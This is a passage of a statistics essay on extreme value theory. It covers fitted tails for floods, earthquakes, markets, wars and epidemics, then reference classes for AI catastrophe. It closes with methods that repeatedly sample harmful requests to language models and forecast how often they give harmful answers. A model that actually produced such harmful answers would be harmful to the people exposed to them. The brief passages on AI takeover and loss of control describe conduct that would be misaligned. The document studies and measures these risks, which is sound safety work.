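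Telling a $\xi$ of 1 from 1.5 is also a modest goal. With 1,000 such events and an estimate of 1, the interval for $\xi$ still runs from 0.88 to 1.12. If we hold the scale fixed, the probability of passing 800 million deaths ranges from 0.2 to 5 in a million.

Small samples also distort the estimates. Hoffmann and Börner find that small samples lead to overestimates of extreme losses on average. By their formula, with 100 events and $\xi = 0.5$, the average estimate of the level that only one event in 1,000 exceeds is 29% too high. Belzile and Davison (2020), however, warn that a generalised Pareto fit tends to understate extremes when extrapolated too far. Both can be true if most samples give an estimate that is too low and a few give one that is much too high. In that case, someone with a single sample will probably underestimate the risk.

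*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference 2025) compares extreme value methods with counting how often an event occurs. Estimating a small probability $p$ to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about $480/p$ independent samples by counting, or 480 million if $p$ is one in a million. If the data are known to follow a pure power law, and it is known where the power law starts, about 150,000 samples are enough by their formula, because the number needed grows only with the square of $\log(1/p)$.

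Most of that reduction in samples depends on knowing the exact family of distributions. When the data came from a generalised Pareto distribution with unknown shape and scale, a widely used method of estimating the two needed *more* samples than counting for any probability of around one in a million or higher, even though the fitted form was exactly right. In another test, where the fitted form was right only in the limit, even a billion samples did not bring the estimate of a probability of about one in a million within 10% of the truth at any threshold tested. The paper's proof that the method works given enough data covers only $\xi$ below 0.5, which excludes every column of the table above.

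The estimated probability of an extreme value depends heavily on the choice of distribution family. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the estimated probability of exceeding 16.3 is about 4 in a million with a bell curve and about 1,000 times higher with a generalised Pareto fit.

This warning is about precision. It doesn't make counting a substitute, because counting needs many more than $1/p$ observations, which nobody has for disasters. Extreme value fits can also do well in practice. *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems* (2020) found that in a realistic climate model they outperformed counting and two more sophisticated simulation methods given the same amount of computing.

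The reliability of an estimate also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) tested power-law fits on simulated data by estimating the probability of an event as large as the biggest in the sample. The absolute error was fairly small even with 40 observations. When the biggest event was a planted outlier, the estimate could be several times off in small samples, but it was accurate with a few hundred observations. In the worked example, by contrast, the target is 800,000 times the threshold, so it lies far beyond all the data unless the sample already contains some enormous disasters.

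### When the average becomes infinite

The average excess over the threshold is $\sigma/(1-\xi)$. With a scale of $\sigma$ = 1,000 deaths, it is 2,000 deaths at $\xi = 0.5$, 10,000 at $\xi = 0.9$ and 100,000 at $\xi = 0.99$. At $\xi = 1$ it becomes infinite, because each doubling of severity halves the probability. Events between one and two million deaths then contribute as much to the average as events between two and four million, and every further doubling adds the same amount again. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) compares this to the St Petersburg lottery, which pays $2^n$ dollars with probability $2^{-n}$. Every possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, although few people would pay even \$20 for a ticket.

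The exceedance probabilities remain well defined, as the last column of the table shows, but methods that rely on averages break down. The average of past losses doesn't settle as data accumulate, but jumps whenever a new record arrives. An insurer that tries to spread its risk by swapping one such risk for half shares in two independent ones instead raises its chance of exceeding any given loss above the minimum. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) reviews this result for power-law risks and extends it.

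Such tails appear in several kinds of loss data. Chen and Wang collect published estimates that imply a $\xi$ of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 for losses from both nuclear accidents and cyberattacks. But it is hard to be sure that $\xi$ exceeds 1. In one study on their list, of operating losses at banks, six of eight business lines had estimates of $\xi$ above 1, but only two were significantly above it.

No disaster can kill infinitely many people. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) look for a way to account for that limit while still using extreme value theory. They list 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. About 25 of them killed more than 200,000, and for these they estimate $\xi = 1.62$, with a standard error of 0.52. An ordinary 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 2.6. In the worked example above, that range of $\xi$ would give probabilities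 from 3 in 10 billion to 4 in 1,000.

Their way of handling the limit, which Taleb and Cirillo (2015) introduced in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, is to stretch the scale before fitting. If $L$ is the smallest toll counted and $H$ the world population, a toll of $y$ becomes

$$z = L - H\,\ln\!\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right).$$

This barely changes tolls far below $H$. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million. But 7.6 billion deaths, out of a population of 7.7 billion, become about 33 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. They fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched values, which have no upper limit, and then convert back to get a finite average, which they call the shadow mean. For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, while the average for the recorded epidemics is 13.9 million.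 The estimate of $\xi$ stayed above 1 when they randomly changed each toll by up to 20%, and when they deleted up to seven epidemics.

Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that nothing justifies this particular stretch. He compared several ways of ending the tail, all with the same $\xi$, and the average of tolls above 200,000 ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, with the highest figure coming from Cirillo and Taleb's formula. His simulation of a sharp cut-off at the world population gave 17.9 million, although Taleb and Cirillo had written that such a cut-off would give a higher average than theirs. He attributes the difference to an odd feature of their formula, which concentrates probability just below the death of everyone.

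Corral's objection seems right, and it applies to probabilities as well as averages. Cirillo and Taleb's formula lowers the probability of more than 800 million deaths by only about 3% compared with a power law that has no limit. If the tail instead starts to fall exponentially at around 10% of the world population, as in one of Corral's alternatives, the probability drops to about a ninth of its value under the unlimited power law. The real cut-off probably lies beyond the largest epidemic on record, so even careful analysis of the existing data can't locate it.

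### Dragon kings

Extrapolation assumes that the largest events are bigger versions of the smaller ones, so that a great earthquake, for example, is a small one that kept growing. The physicist Didier Sornette argues in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) that this assumption is often false. He claims that some of the most extreme events come from a separate, self-amplifying mechanism and are larger or more frequent than the rest of the distribution implies. He calls them dragon kings because they are exceptionally large ("kings") and different in kind from other events ("dragons").

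His clearest example is a material breaking under load. Small cracks release bursts of energy whose sizes follow a power law. Then one crack grows uncontrollably and the whole piece snaps, releasing many times more energy than the largest earlier burst. Even with a perfect record of the small cracks, no one could have predicted the size of that final release.

Sornette makes a similar argument about stock markets. The Nasdaq falls 10% in one day about once every four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen once in a billion trading days, or about four million years. Yet markets have lost 30% or more in a few days several times in recent decades. Losses cause further losses during a crash, so statistics on single days understate the risk. He therefore measures whole runs of losses from peak to trough, and finds that the largest runs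 lie well outside the pattern of the others.

The statistical evidence for dragon kings is disputed. In *Black swans or dragon kings?*, Janczura and Weron (2011) examined 1,543 such runs on the Nasdaq between 1971 and 2000. When they fitted a curve to all the runs, as Sornette had done, nearly all of the largest 10% looked like outliers. When they fitted the same kind of curve to the large runs alone, none did. They concluded that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature". Their test also found nothing anomalous about the three costliest American catastrophes of 1990 to 2004: Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center. The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the evidence as inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes. Sornette's side has continued its work, and *Mastering Uncertainty*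 (2025) reports that his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares.

But the mere possibility of dragon kings is enough to undermine an upper bound. Suppose a small share $q$ of events above the threshold come from a runaway mechanism and kill more than 800 million people. With no such disaster in 62 events, the zero-failure formula used for clean records shows only that $q$ is below 4.7%, at 95% confidence. The fitted tail may put the probability of such a death toll at 6 in a trillion, but the same data are compatible with a probability billions of times higher. The superintelligence that Hubinger fears would be a separate mechanism of this kind.

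### From an estimate to a bound

A fitted tail gives an estimate. To get an upper bound, we have to replace the fitted parameters with the worst values consistent with the data. Suppose 62 events give $\xi = 1$ and we know the scale is 1,000 deaths. The estimated probability of exceeding 800 million deaths is then about 1 in 800,000. The 95% upper limit for $\xi$ is roughly 1.42, which raises the probability to about 5 in 100,000, or 43 times the estimate.

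A 95% limit can be too low 5% of the time, and Ahn and colleagues argue that a cautious assessment has to add that 5% to the ceiling, just as it adds doubt about the assumptions. They propose making the permitted error as small as the probability being bounded. This is practical when samples are easy to obtain, because reducing the error from 5% to one in a million takes only about four times as many. With only 62 events, the same change raises the upper limit for $\xi$ to about 2.2 and the ceiling to roughly 1 in 700. Even that figure relies on a bell-curve approximation for the error in $\xi$, which may fail so far into the tail. Belzile and Davison (2020) call such symmetric intervals potentially "appallingly bad" for small probabilities and recommend intervals that allow for asymmetric errors.

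The ceiling also depends on conditions that the 62 events can't establish. The events must come from a single stable process and be close to independent. The ceiling also needs a separate bound on how often events pass the threshold, because the fit describes only how severe they are once they do. No runaway mechanism may operate at severities beyond the data. The generalised Pareto form must hold, to within a known error, from 1,000 deaths to 800 million. The theorem doesn't supply that error, since it describes what happens as the threshold rises without limit. The data can't supply it either, because two tails can match at every severity recorded so far and differ at higher ones.

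Knowledge from outside the data can fill some of these gaps, as collisional physics does for asteroids. A physical maximum can also help. If a river valley can hold only so much water, the probability of a flood deeper than that is zero. The size of the human population similarly limits the death toll of any disaster, so the average death toll must be finite. But this limit doesn't bound the probability of extinction, because extinction is the case where the death toll reaches the limit.

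## How fitted tails have performed for floods, earthquakes, markets, wars and pandemics

The Netherlands has used fitted tails for longer than most countries, and with the best results. In January 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed 1,836 people there, according to *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018). The mathematician David van Dantzig then calculated how much to raise the dikes to minimise the combined cost of construction and expected flood damage. His 1956 answer was 2.48 metres, and *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017), which rebuilt his model, got 2.35 metres.

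The standard for flood defences in the crowded west of the Netherlands became a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. At Hoek van Holland, near Rotterdam, that level is about 5 metres above the Dutch zero mark, while the 1953 surge reached 3.85 metres. The design level is therefore only a little over a metre above the worst flood observed, even though 10,000 years is far longer than any tide record.

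The extrapolation is this short because water levels have a thin tail. Wind can push only so much water against a coast, and the tide under the surge is predictable centuries ahead. Suppose a hundred years of records contain a hundred storms above some threshold, with a scale of 40 centimetres. If ξ is zero, the 1 in 10,000 level is 3.7 metres above the threshold. The standard error of ξ is 0.1. Lowering ξ by that much gives 2.4 metres, and raising it gives 6.0. That is a wide range for a builder, but it amounts to a few metres of dike height. Physical models of storms can narrow it, and a cautious government can pay for a higher dike to cover the uncertainty that remains. Cirillo and Taleb cite the Dutch dikes as a precedent for using extreme value theory on pandemics, where the same uncertainty about ξ has much larger effects.

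The 1 in 10,000 figure depends on the tide record and the physics. The dikes' own record since 1953 is too short to confirm it. The sea has not broken through in 73 years, but by the zero-failure formula this shows only that the yearly chance is below about 4%, or 400 times the standard.

The figure also covers only the water level, not whether the dike holds. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) uses a 10% chance, taken from Dutch guidance, that a defence fails when the water reaches its design height. Dikes can also fail without high water. In August 2003, a peat canal dike at Wilnis dried out in a hot summer and slid away. The rising sea slowly changes the distribution that van Dantzig fitted, so the Dutch have to keep re-estimating it.

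### The earthquake that the maps left out

Seismologists also have a reliable empirical law. In most regions, the number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The energy an earthquake releases rises about 32-fold with each unit, so the distribution of energy has a power-law tail with ξ of about 1.5. The law can't hold for arbitrarily large earthquakes because faults have finite length, so a hazard map needs a maximum magnitude for each fault.

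Japanese government mapmakers divided the fault off the Tohoku coast into segments and expected no earthquake much above magnitude 8. On 11 March 2011, several segments broke together in a magnitude 9 earthquake. The tsunami overtopped sea walls as high as 10 metres, and more than 18,000 people died or went missing.

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) attributes failures like this one to bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck. Many seismologists had believed that magnitude 9 earthquakes happen only where a young plate slides quickly under another, which ruled them out in Japan, where the plate is old. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake contradicted that theory, but the maps kept the same maximum magnitude. Geologists had also found sand that a great tsunami carried far inland in 869.

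As defenders of hazard maps point out, one earthquake can't refute most maps, because an event given a 2% chance should sometimes happen. But a maximum magnitude gives any larger earthquake a probability of zero, so a single larger earthquake shows that the maximum was wrong.

Naive extrapolation would have done better here than the expert cut-off. If earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more struck this coast about once a century, the tenfold rule would imply one of magnitude 9 about every thousand years, and the earthquakes of 869 and 2011 were 1,142 years apart. The Dutch engineers and the Japanese mapmakers both used physics to limit the tail, but the Dutch were probably right and the Japanese were wrong. Such a limit is reliable only if the theory behind it is correct, and nothing in the record of smaller earthquakes showed that the Japanese theory was wrong.

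Stein, Geller and Liu recommend that mapmakers state their uncertainties and test each map against later earthquakes, partly to see whether it does better than a map that spreads the hazard evenly. Such a test can take decades even for earthquakes, which happen every day somewhere in the world.

### Losses of 25 standard deviations

Banks can test their tail estimates much faster. Their usual measure, value-at-risk, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability. If the one-day figure at 99% is \$10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. A year or two of trading shows roughly whether the figure is right. But value-at-risk doesn't measure how much more than \$10 million the bank may lose on those days, and if the figure were set for the worst day in 10,000, the bank would expect only one larger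 loss in 40 years.

One simple way to get such figures anyway is to measure the standard deviation (σ, or "sigma") of recent daily returns and assume that returns follow a bell curve. In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, explained heavy losses at one of the bank's funds by saying it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators described this as the kind of event that happens once in 100,000 years.

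Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* how often daily losses of different sizes would occur under a bell curve. A loss of 5 standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years. For a loss of 8, the expected wait is longer than the age of the universe. For a loss of 25, it is about $1.3 \times 10^{135}$ years, so the commentators' estimate was too short by 130 orders of magnitude. Bad luck can't plausibly explain losses that rare, and the sensible conclusion is that the bell curve was the wrong model.

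Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom (ξ = 1/3), a common fat-tailed model of daily returns, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years. That would be bad luck, but not absurdly unlikely. Dowd and colleagues therefore go too far when they dismiss the defence that real losses have fatter tails. They argue that the probability could be $10^{100}$ times higher and still be so small that it makes no practical difference. Goldman also saw such losses "several days in a row", which suggests that it had measured its standard deviation in a calm period and that the market had since become more volatile, partly because traders were reacting to one another's losses.

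*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that an observer can reject a wrong model without knowing the right one. Its example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners blamed a "10 sigma" event. Suppose that before the collapse we thought the bell curve a million times more likely to be the right model than a Student's t alternative. The bell curve gives such a loss a probability of about 1 in $10^{23}$, and the alternative gives it about 1 in 5,000. By Bayes' rule, a single such loss moves the odds from a million to one in favour of the bell curve to more than 20 trillion to one against it, but this correction comes only after the loss has happened.

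Can we limit the probability of a crash without choosing a curve at all? *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) pursues this idea with 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022, which had a mean of 0.031% and a standard deviation of 1.187%. A one-day fall of 15% is 12.7 standard deviations below that mean. A bell curve gives it a probability of about 5 in $10^{37}$. An old result called Cantelli's inequality gives a ceiling for *any* distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. At $k$ standard deviations it is

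$$\frac{1}{1+k^2},$$

which here comes to 0.6%, or one trading day in 161. The Dow has actually fallen that far in one day once since 1896, in October 1987. The ceiling holds, but it is about 200 times higher than the historical frequency, which is what we pay for assuming so little. It also requires the true standard deviation, which a calm sample may understate. For a power law with ξ of 0.5 or more, the standard deviation is infinite and the method gives no ceiling below 1. This rules it out for wars and epidemics if the fits described below are right.

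### Wars and the long peace

In the 1940s, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, had 16.6 million. A new war began every 1.91 years on average.

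Both laws held. The 51 wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with ξ of about 1.9. To show how strange such a distribution is, Clauset imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone walking past these people in random order would see many short ones and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

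The dispute over whether war has declined is about whether we are making that mistake. Historians call the decades since 1945 the "long peace", and Steven Pinker has argued that violence has been falling for centuries. Clauset counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, by keeping the dates of the wars and drawing their sizes at random from the record. In 62% of these histories, some stretch of 64 years or more was at least as peaceful as the one since 1940. If large wars continued at the post-war pace, the difference would take about another hundred years to become statistically significant.

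The 62% may overstate how ordinary the long peace is, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. People who believe in the long peace usually date it from 1945 for a reason, such as nuclear weapons or the new alliances. If we fix the dividing line at 1940 in advance and scatter the 24 large wars at random over the whole period, the chance that five or fewer land in the last 64 years is about 10%, which is mild evidence of a change. But drawing the line just after the start of the worst war in the record weakens this evidence, because almost any period would look peaceful compared with what came before.

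Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reach a similar conclusion from a much longer record. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao. For the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimate a ξ of 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. Conflicts with more than five million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random, there is about an even chance of going sixty years without one, so a gap that long is unremarkable.

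But the 93-year average gap depends on how they count deaths. When they rescale each death toll to today's world population, so that an ancient war that killed 1% of humanity counts as 72 million deaths, the average gap shrinks to 35 years and the chance of sixty quiet years drops to 18%. Clauset objects that this rescaling assumes a war grows in proportion to the number of people alive, including those nowhere near it, and that population growth alone then makes war appear to decline.

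The death tolls for older wars are also unreliable. Historians' estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb allow that even the usual figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. The "Mongol invasions" group many separate wars under one name. To check whether these problems matter, Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold at random, 100,000 times over. ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the trials, so the tail is clearly fat whatever the exact tolls were.

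Cirillo later wrote, in his part of the review *Forecasting* (2020), that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". That is too strong if it suggests that nothing has changed. A test that needs another century of data to detect a halving of the rate of large wars can't detect one now, so its failure to detect one is weak evidence of constancy. Clauset acknowledges this and concludes only that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. He accepts that known mechanisms, such as trade and alliances, make war less likely. He finds the constancy mysterious, since the number of states, the population and the weapons have changed enormously. Peace in Europe and more war elsewhere may have happened to cancel out.

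Under Clauset's model, the chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. A war of that size is within the range of the data. Extending his fitted line to 800 million battle deaths, about 50 times as many as in the largest war on record, gives a chance of roughly 6% per century. Moving the exponent up or down by two standard errors changes the result to 1% or 26%. All these extrapolations assume that a war so large would be the same kind of event as the smaller ones, which may be false. We can't learn what nuclear weapons can do from the record of Roman wars, for example. Cirillo and Taleb point out that no war in ancient Italy could have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas a modern one could reach everybody.

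### Attacks and epidemics

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist attack. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard examined whether an attack that large was surprising given the rest of the record. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed 9/11. They then fitted several tails, because a power law, a log-normal curve (a bell curve for the logarithm of the toll) and a stretched exponential all described the data acceptably, and repeated each fit on many random resamples of the data. They estimated the probability of at least one attack that large over the period at between 11% and 35%.

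This is one of the better results for fitted tails. The hijackers used a method that nobody had used on that scale, yet the toll was in line with decades of bombings and shootings, which suggests that new methods of killing don't always produce a new tail. The estimate hardly changed when the two researchers stopped the data at 1998. Still, they made it after the event. The probability they forecast for the following decade was close to the historical one, and a forecast in that range can't really fail, because neither another attack that deadly nor the absence of one would be surprising. They also didn't average their models into one number, since averaging can hide doubt about the form of the tail and make the result look more precise than it is.

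Researchers disagree about the form of the tail for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb concluded from 72 epidemics that the average toll appears infinite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fits the same 72 tolls equally well. He then simulated 72 epidemics from that curve and ran Cirillo and Taleb's checks on them. One check divides the largest toll so far by the running total, a ratio that should eventually fall to zero if the average is finite. Cirillo and Taleb took its failure to fall in the real data as a sign of an infinite average, but it doesn't fall in Corral's simulated data either, because 72 events are too few. The log-normal was no better than a power law only for the 21 largest epidemics, which each killed more than about 350,000 people.

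This dispute makes little difference to the estimated probability of a worst case. With Corral's fitted values, an epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people has about a 1 in 330 chance of killing more than 800 million, or 10% of humanity. With Cirillo and Taleb's, the chance is about 1 in 220, even though only one of the two fitted curves has an infinite mean. The uncertainty about ξ within either approach changes this estimate far more.

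Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, built a larger dataset of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and antibiotics later changed how epidemics end. They measured intensity as deaths per thousand people in the world per year, and found a ξ of 1.40 for the 182 epidemics with known tolls. They sensibly held this shape fixed over four centuries but let the number of new epidemics per year vary, since it had changed ninefold. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-181-years event when it struck and is now a once-in-877-years event. They also warn that new diseases may emerge up to three times as often in coming decades, which could cut the 877 years to 292.

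The 877-year figure is a correction. When Marani and colleagues published the paper in August 2021, it gave 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) changed the interval to 730 to 1,081 years, which doesn't overlap the original. A confidence interval accounts for scatter in the data but assumes the calculation is right. This calculation appeared in a leading journal with public data and code, and its result still changed by more than a factor of two.

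Before the correction, Marani and colleagues also told a conference that a pandemic killing most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine took only a year. If half the world's population died in one year, that would be 500 deaths per thousand people, almost 90 times the intensity of the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their record. Four centuries of data can't show whether the power law continues that far.

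### Borrowing a record for AI

There have been no large AI disasters from which to fit a tail, so the obvious approach is to borrow the tail's shape, ξ, from one of these records. The table shows, for each field's estimate of ξ, the probability that an AI-caused incident that has already killed more than 1,000 people goes on to kill more than 800 million. It assumes that the death toll follows a pure power law above 1,000.

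| Record | ξ | Chance of passing 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | 0.71 | 1 in 180 million |
| Wars and mass killings, years 1–2015 | 1.50 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Epidemics since 429 BC | 1.62 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 1.89 | 1 in 1,300 |

The highest estimate is more than 100,000 times the lowest, and we could argue for using any row. An AI-assisted attack by a small group resembles terrorism, a self-spreading program resembles an epidemic, and a struggle between states with automated weapons resembles a war. The fits start at different thresholds and count different kinds of deaths, but even if we made them consistent, we would still have to choose a row. We also can't estimate from any of these records how often AI incidents pass 1,000 deaths.

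This is the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and no rule picks out the right one. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tackles it by collecting many classes at once, for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. The averages for individual classes, over a fifty-year period, are spread even more widely than the overall range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6:

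| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Current AI systems, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Species driven extinct by a much more capable one | 6.7% | 0.5% |

Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. They differ because the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates in a class, while the geometric mean gives much more weight to the low ones. Even without any arguments about AI, the choice of mean changes the answer by a factor of more than 100.

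The species class shows how much judgement goes into a single entry, because the same extinctions can give very different frequencies. About half of all species of large land animals, including mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, the frequency is 50%. Averaged over the eight species of great ape, it is about 6%, because the other seven have caused no known extinctions. Averaged over 450 primate species, it is 0.1%.

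No earlier invention has caused extinction, so the result depends entirely on the prior and the number of inventions counted. Freitas-Groff uses a standard prior that gives an average risk of $0.5/(n+1)$ after $n$ cases without extinction. Seven threatening inventions would give 6.25% and 80 would give 0.6%, close to the two ends of the published range. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the list is subjective, because it depends on what people would have found threatening at the time and on whether inventions such as nuclear fission and the hydrogen bomb count as one or two.

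Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI extinction has a reference class, and they think estimating its probability from past events is hopeless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that animal extinctions and past industrial revolutions are no evidence about the two things that matter most, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. A government that restricts people's freedom on the basis of a probability owes them a justification, and a comparison with extinct animals doesn't provide one.

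The usual reply is that every event is unique in some respect, so uniqueness can't be a reason to give up on forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, used the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever left, but forecasters could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and place events on a spectrum. It starts with coin tosses, followed by car accidents, where changing the dataset might shift the estimate by 20%, then geopolitical events and, far beyond them, AI extinction.

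Freitas-Groff adds that forecasters who start from a base rate and then adjust it tend to do better than those who rely on the details of the case. Using several reference classes also shows which comparisons a person must favour to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million has to explain why the fate of other species is irrelevant, while an estimate of 90% requires an explanation of why so many alarming inventions turned out to be survivable.

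Both sides have a point, because they want the number for different purposes. A rough frequency from a debatable reference class is a better starting guess than nothing, and Freitas-Groff offers these figures only as priors for others to revise. A ceiling, however, has to hold under every reference class that we can't rule out. The collection contains one such ceiling, the extinction risk per invention that would leave less than a 1% chance of surviving as many threatening inventions as we have. It lies between 5.5% and 49%, depending on how the inventions are counted. The whole range assumes that the next invention is no more dangerous than the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

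## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

Researchers can estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer by asking it the same question thousands of times and counting the harmful answers, so they don't need to rely on records of wars or epidemics. They can also forecast a rate from a small sample and check it against a much larger one, so they have been able to test tail methods directly on AI.

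### The probability that a query goes wrong

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question 999 times and give a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces a given behaviour. If that probability is small, a test that takes only one answer to the query will usually miss the behaviour.

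Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much such a test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to trick the models. They first collected one answer per request, with the model choosing the most likely next word at every step. Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A separate AI model, the judge, decided which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

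| Model | In one answer | At least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than this. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers was a mistake, the error rate was only about 1 in 50,000, which would produce flags on 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests. Unless Llama's refusals are harder to judge than Olmo's, most of its 74% comes from harmful answers.

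A few bad queries can account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose a model receives a million queries, one with an elicitation probability of 50% and the rest with one in a billion each. That query accounts for 99.8% of the expected harmful answers, and a random test of 1,000 of the queries would miss it 99.9% of the time. Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, which they call the worst-query risk.

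They also forecast the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one harmful answer when users send each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. This can be high even when no single query is bad. A million queries with an elicitation probability of one in a million each give an aggregate risk of 63%, and Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

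### Extrapolating from ten scores

Their method starts by converting each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score is easier to extrapolate than the probability because it has no upper limit, while a probability can't exceed 1. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, and 50% has a score of 0.4.

Jones and colleagues then assume that the tail of the scores falls off exponentially, which is the case $\xi = 0$ in the limit theorems of extreme value theory. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, this gives a straight line:

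$$\ln(1/n) = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, use the line to find $\psi_n$ for a larger $n$, and convert the result back into a probability with $p = \exp(-\exp(-\psi))$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.0005% and 0.06%. The score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, so we should expect a highest score of about −1.5 among 10,000 queries and −1.0 among 100,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 1.1% and 6.6%, compared with about 0.06% for the worst query in the test.

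The slope is estimated from only ten scores, so its standard error is about a third of its value, even if the exponential form is exactly right. Changing the slope by that much in either direction would move the forecast for 100,000 queries from 6.6% to 1% or 19%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the elicitation probabilities on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

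The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Fitting the tail separately helped because a curve fitted to ordinary queries provides little information about the worst ones.

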